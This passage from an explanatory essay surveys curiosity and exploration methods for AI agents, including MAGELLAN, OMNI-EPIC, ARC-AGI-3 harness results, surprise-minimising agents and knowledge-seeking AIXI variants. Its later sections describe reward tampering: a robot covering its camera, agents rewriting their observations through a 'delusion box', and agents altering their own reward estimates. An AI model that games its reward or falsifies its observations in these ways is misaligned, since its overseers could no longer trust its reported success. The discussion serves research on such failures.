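A single round of testing, with ten attempts at each of 10,000 goals, would take 100,000 attempts, during which the agent would learn nothing. Of the methods that did not rely on expert-defined goal groups, only MAGELLAN let the agent master all the goals in Little-Zoo. Its estimates were about as good as those based on expert-defined groups, and the agent also adapted faster when researchers introduced new goals during training.

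Little-Zoo suits the method well because Gaven and colleagues designed it so that one could tell by common sense which goals go together. Elsewhere, very different tasks can have similar descriptions. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is much harder. An agent could eventually learn this difference, but its first estimate would be wrong.

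### Asking a model what people would find interesting

MAGELLAN's objective is average success over all goals, weighted equally, so it does not favour valuable skills over trivial ones. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this gap by using a language model to help select tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. It starts from the observation that people easily recognise an interesting task but cannot define "interesting" well enough to write a formula for it. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have learned to make the same judgement.

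Suppose an agent in a building game can collect one log, two logs, three logs and so on, or build a table. Each larger number of logs is a slightly different goal and may offer some progress. A language model can recognise that carrying a seventh log adds little to carrying six, while a table makes other things possible. An agent that relied on visit counts or a measure of error would have to learn this from its own experience, if those measures could represent it at all.

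The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses language models to invent the tasks and code the environments where an agent will attempt them. The first model proposes a task, drawing on a few related earlier tasks. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile.

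It helps to judge a task after inventing it because the archive is too large for the model to read all at once, and because language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones. *OMNI-EPIC* compares the procedure to research, in which people build on a few earlier works and then check the literature to see whether their idea is new.

This judge would reject the textual noisy TV more readily than CDE's bonus would, because a random string of words is unlikely but plainly dull. However, if designers trained the model that invents tasks to win the judge's approval, it could learn to describe ordinary tasks in exciting language, and the judge might accept them. *OMNI-EPIC* reduces this risk by giving the judge the environment's code as well as the task's description, though code can also look more original than it is.

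### How these filters compare with human ones

In terms of the rational analysis, MAGELLAN estimates the expected gain from practising a goal but not the need for it. A judge of interestingness comes closer to estimating need, because people tend to write about what has proved useful or important to them. But this is the need of people in general, and a particular agent's needs may be different. A warehouse robot may need to learn how one type of crate slides on a wet floor, and have little use for most of what people find fascinating. A better agent would weight progress by the tasks it expects to face, and use the judge only when it doesn't know what those tasks will be.

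The artificial filters are less like acquired interest, which changes as a person learns. *OMNI-EPIC*'s archive works somewhat like this, since each accepted task becomes a possible starting point for others and changes what counts as new. But the judge's criteria for what is interesting stay the same unless someone retrains the model. People's interests also differ, which spreads a community's attention over many subjects, whereas agents that share a judge would tend to overlook the same things.

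A language model that judges what is interesting has learned from human text, which covers popular subjects more than neglected ones. An agent that relies on the model may therefore neglect a subject for as little reason as a pupil put off by a stereotype.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent in an unlimited space of tasks needs some prior idea of what is worthwhile, even a flawed one. Suppose that 100 of every million possible tasks are worth doing. An agent that picks at random will find one in every 10,000 attempts, on average. Suppose also that an imperfect judge approves half of the worthwhile tasks and 1% of the others. About one in 200 approved tasks is then worthwhile, so an agent that attempts only approved tasks finds worthwhile ones about 50 times as fast.

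The reply is right about speed, but the other 50 tasks remain out of reach. Adding some random exploration, the usual safeguard, hardly helps in so large a space. If the agent makes 10,000 attempts and chooses a tenth of them at random, it can expect to find about 45 worthwhile tasks that the judge approved and 0.05 that the judge missed. A second judge that misses different tasks would help more, as would a rule that sends the agent back to a supposedly dull area when it makes unexpected progress there.

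The objection is also weaker where something other than human opinion can check the result. CDE's measure of novelty depends on human text too, since a solution is unfamiliar if it differs from what the model learned to write. But an unfamiliar solution with the right answer earns extra reward, so the checker can correct the model's habits. No such checker exists for which task is worthwhile. Researchers could measure a judge's blind spots by giving it tasks from fields that few people valued when its training text ended but that later proved important, and counting how many it rejects.

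### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A flawed prior does less harm to an agent that can quickly learn from what it finds. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this kind of learning with unfamiliar games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are new to the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

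In March, the best models scored 0.51% on the test's restricted games, far below people. In September, GPT-6 Astra surpassed people, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with scores under the standard harness. The November scores under the standard harness are as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

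| Model and month of release in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's near-perfect score, because the first used the standard harness and the second used the adapter. Under the standard harness, the best score still rose more than tenfold between July and November.

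Memory explains much of the difference between the columns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% without it at the highest. An agent that forgets why it took an action has to repeat the action to find out. People remember their reasons from one move to the next, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models.

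The strongest agents explore by testing explanations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running offline on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules, and saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. It has no separately trained policy for exploring. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude models, the system scored 99% on the public games.

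Exploration of this kind is close to seeking information gain. If four explanations of a button are equally likely, an action that would rule out two of them gains 1 bit of information, whatever the screen looks like afterwards. A novelty bonus would favour an action that led to a new screen, even if all four explanations predicted that screen. These agents choose informative actions by reasoning about the game, without a bonus computed at each step. The scores are not evidence of whether the companies used curiosity bonuses to train the underlying models.

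The human baseline is weaker than it may appear. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. It paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had more reason to finish quickly than to save moves. A model can compute for a long time between moves without losing points. The results show that the best models now need less experience than a typical person to work out such a game, but not that they need less thought.

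The games also leave out the hardest part of choosing what to explore. Their rules are deterministic, so an agent never has to abandon something because it is random. Each game has a goal, which makes some discoveries matter more than others. An agent could therefore score 100% without being able to judge which games are worth playing.

Researchers could study what language models choose to explore by adapting the free-choice experiments on people. They could give models a range of subjects, unlimited time and no task, then record which subjects the models choose, when they leave each one and whether they return to it in later sessions. They would need to vary the order and wording of the options, because a model may pick whatever comes first or sounds most impressive. Asking models what interests them would provide weaker evidence, since a model can answer by repeating what people usually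 say.

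## When an artificial agent gains by not knowing

The agents in the last three sections gained by finding things out, and bad news never reduced their bonus. But an artificial agent can gain by not knowing if its reward depends on what it observes rather than on what is true. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera shows no dirt. It can earn points by cleaning or by covering the camera. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that information matters only as a guide to action.

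Most of what researchers know about agents that gain by not knowing comes from mathematical arguments about idealised designs. The experiments mainly concern agents rewarded for avoiding surprise.

### The dark room

The free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, holds that organisms act to keep surprise low over the long run. Free energy is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that if animals only wanted to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, but they don't.

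The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an animal expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that natural selection and learning give animals prior expectations, such as not being dehydrated, and that most animals would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. Suppose an animal is built to expect light 99% of the time. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, while each moment of light has a surprise of only 0.01 nats. If the animal's expectations came from experience instead, and it had spent 99% of its life in the dark, these values would be reversed.

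The reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it makes the theory hard to test because a researcher can attribute almost any behaviour to a suitable expectation. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. *The Problems with Prediction* lists this worry about empirical content among several that people call the dark-room problem. The reply also means that someone has to choose an artificial agent's expectations.

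Active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, has a further reply. It assumes that agents choose the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy, which Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write in a form equivalent to

$$G(a) = -E[\ln p^*(o)] - I(s;o),$$

where $p^*(o)$ is high for observations the agent prefers, and $I(s;o)$ is how much the agent expects the observation $o$ to tell it about the hidden state of the world $s$. Suppose an agent has no preference between finding food and finding nothing, so $p^*$ is 0.5 for both. Sitting in an empty dark room has an expected free energy of 0.69. Opening a cupboard that is equally likely to contain food or nothing has the same first term, but the agent expects to gain 0.69 nats of information, so the total is 0. The agent opens the cupboard. Without the information term, the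 two options would tie.

The dispute is about where that term comes from. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derived what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future events and found that it discourages exploration. Subtracting expected information gain from it yields expected free energy. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as explicitly constructed to produce information-seeking. Sweeney and colleagues call minimising it a modelling postulate, but add that its form also emerges from a broader theory in statistical physics. The reply therefore gives engineers a workable design, but it does not show that avoiding surprise alone leads to exploration.

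### Agents that avoid surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that minimise surprise. The reward at each step is $\ln p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is how probable the current state is given the states the agent has met so far in the episode. Familiar states therefore earn the agent more reward than unfamiliar ones.

An agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly with this reward alone. Blocks keep falling even if the player does nothing, and the board soon becomes cluttered and different at every step. Clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty and therefore familiar. Agents with novelty bonuses instead built ever more varied patterns of blocks until they lost. Surprise-minimising agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

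These worlds are unstable, meaning that surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. Berseth and colleagues measured this instability by comparing agents with random play. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent reduced the entropy of the states it met by 11.9, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5. In Berzerk, an Atari game, the reduction was 2.9 and the increase was 17.2. An agent in Berzerk can meet little surprise without doing anything clever, so Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games.

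Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the dark-room problem in practice in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. In a maze where nothing moved, a surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the same kind of agent learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly causes no more surprises. A surprise-seeking agent solved the maze but did not catch the butterflies.

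Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or reduce surprise. It favours the goal that produces the larger percentage change in entropy compared with a random agent. For example, if the entropy is 10 under random movement, 16 when seeking surprise and 8 when avoiding it, the changes are 60% and 20%, so the agent will mostly seek surprise. This agent solved the maze, survived in Tetris and caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map. On a small map, where both goals changed the entropy about equally, it settled on seeking surprise, which meant avoiding butterflies. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, control over entropy had little to do with the score.

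*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proposes a single reward that needs no switch. In its ideal form, the reward is expected information gain minus $\lambda$ times the randomness that would remain if the agent knew how the world worked. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the first flip of an unknown coin is worth 0.193 − 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.09. After a hundred flips, half of them heads, the next is worth about −0.13, so the agent has a reason to leave the coin. A dark room that it fully understands is worth 0. Such an agent would explore while it had something to learn and might then go to the dark room and stay there. The paper's program estimates information gain from visit counts, so it may not always behave like the ideal formula.

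An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may still need curiosity to find a predictable situation. Berseth and colleagues put an agent in a haunted house where enemies chased it unless it found a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The surprise-minimising reward alone did not make it explore enough to reach the room. When they added a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, the agent learned to search for the doors, which exposed it to more surprise at first but much less afterwards.

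### The delusion box

A surprise-minimising agent has to find a calm place or make one. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its observations directly. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The box runs any program the agent gives it, but at first it passes every observation through unchanged.

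They considered four agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its experience and plans the best response. The agents differ in what they value:

- The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent, which wants to observe that it has reached a goal, makes the box display the shortest series of observations that would count as success.
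- The prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its observations correctly, makes the box display something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to rule out as many explanations of the world as possible, does not keep using the box.

The argument for the reward-seeking agent compares two expected rewards. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

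$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, it will do so by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists.

A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a box that displays what the agent told it to display. Suppose eight explanations of the outside world are equally likely, and each real experiment rules out half of those that remain. Three experiments would leave the agent with one explanation, but three messages from the box would rule out none. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked in this way.

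The reward-seeking agent has falsified its reward, but it can still read its other inputs from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau point out that this becomes a problem if the world can damage the agent's code. The prediction-seeking agent must watch for threats to keep making predictions, but watching leads to prediction errors.

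None of this has been tested experimentally, because no computer could run these agents. Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" where they lack full proofs, and they assume that the agent has already learned enough to suspect that the box exists. An agent could also avoid the problem in ways other than seeking knowledge. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of the world it infers from its observations, so that a false picture of success would not count.

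### Knowledge that noise cannot imitate

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent values observations it considers improbable, which works only if the world is deterministic. Each explanation then predicts exactly one observation, so whatever the agent sees rules out every explanation that predicted something else. If the world contains noise, an improbable observation may rule out nothing. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the agent might stare at television static forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

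*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes the flaw by making the agent maximise expected information gain. Suppose the agent has two equally likely explanations of the world. In both, a television will show one of 1,024 pictures at random, but a box contains a key in only one.

| Action | Uncertainty about the observation | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
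|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Open the box | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that seeks improbable observations watches the television, which offers 10 bits to the box's 1, while an agent that seeks information gain opens the box. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps it could never leave. The dark room is such a trap if every action there leads to the same observation. A prediction-seeking agent would have no reason to leave, but a knowledge-seeking agent would lose everything it could have learned elsewhere.

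*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrated the difference in a small gridworld with a source of random observations next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed at that source, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally. The designers built this world to trap the first two agents, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often such traps occur.

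The proof assumes that the agent's possible explanations include the true one and that the agent updates its beliefs exactly. No practical agent meets these assumptions. In the version that covers every computable world, the required calculation is impossible even in principle. An agent whose explanations all assume the television follows a pattern would keep revising them and could mistake the revisions for knowledge.

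Inexact updating can also make information harmful. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that misleading text can leave a language-model agent more uncertain than it was before it searched. An agent that cannot recognise unreliable pages may do better not to read some of them, just as Neth's Ann may do better not to watch the first coin toss.

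The proof also does not show that an agent with an information-gain bonus is safe from delusion. The theoretical agent values the change in its beliefs, but a practical agent learns from a program's numerical estimate of that change. If it could alter the program or the estimate, it would have the same incentive to do so as any other reward-seeking agent.

### Exploration that can break things

An agent may leave a question open because the experiment could destroy it, which is a better reason than delusion. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

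A simple calculation illustrates the conflict. Suppose one untried action is either fatal or the best available, and an agent tries it on day $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. The chance that it has not tried the action after $N$ days is $1/(N+1)$, which is 1% after 99 days and keeps falling towards zero. If the action is fatal, the agent will eventually die from it. If the daily probability is $1/(n+1)^2$ instead, the agent has an even chance of never trying the action, which protects it if the action is fatal but keeps it from discovering the best action otherwise.

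Designers who want to limit such risks can give the agent a separate estimate of harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the harm at step $t$ and $d$ is a limit that the designer sets. This differs from putting a price on harm. Suppose a new route offers a bonus of 5 and has a 1% chance of breaking the robot. With a penalty of 300 for breakage, the expected cost is 3, so the robot takes the route. With a limit of 0.5% on the chance of breakage, it does not, however large the bonus.

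The estimate of risk is least reliable where the agent has never been. To be 95% confident that the chance of breakage is below 0.5%, a designer would need about 600 trials without an accident. Those trials have to happen somewhere that accidents do no damage, such as a simulator, which must resemble the real route.

A surprise penalty is a cruder way to make an agent cautious, and it needs no estimate of harm. When Berseth and colleagues added their surprise-minimising reward to the ordinary reward for walking, a simulated humanoid learned faster and fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) found that a similar addition kept energy use steadier while the agent explored in an energy-pricing simulation. The penalty suits these tasks because falls and erratic energy use are both unusual and unwanted, but in general it discourages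 harmless novelty as much as dangerous novelty.

An agent that seeks information gain can still be careless with other people's property. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids traps because they would end its learning. But it might learn something by breaking a vase to see how it shatters, and doing so would barely reduce what it could learn later.

### Which human reasons carry over

Danger and effort both have clear counterparts in an artificial agent. Every step, page and calculation uses time that the agent could spend on something else. The people who avoided the most uncertain card tables may have been saving effort, and an agent with limited computing power can have the same reason. An agent that declines a dangerous or laborious experiment is avoiding the experiment rather than the answer, so it should accept the result if someone offers it. A person who dreads a diagnosis may refuse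 to hear it even when they could learn it without risk or effort.

Dread has no counterpart in the standard designs. A reinforcement learner that discovers a route is blocked lowers its estimate of that route and loses nothing further by knowing. A surprise-minimising agent avoids some observations, but not because they are unpleasant. If it had shares, it would look up a loss it was sure of and might refuse to look up an unexpected fortune. The delusion box comes closer, because a reward-seeking agent uses it to replace low rewards with high ones, but the agent does this to collect reward and needs no feeling of distress. A designer could reproduce dread by making reward depend on how pleasant the agent's beliefs are, as in Golman and Loewenstein's theory, but this would give the agent a reason to neglect the evidence it most needs.

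The participants who declined to learn whether their choice would cost someone else money seem to have wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves. The rewards described here also leave out self-image. Language models may be an exception, since they learn from text by people who use ignorance as an excuse in this way. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same choice between $6 and $5, with a free button that reveals the consequences, and counting how often the model declines to press it.
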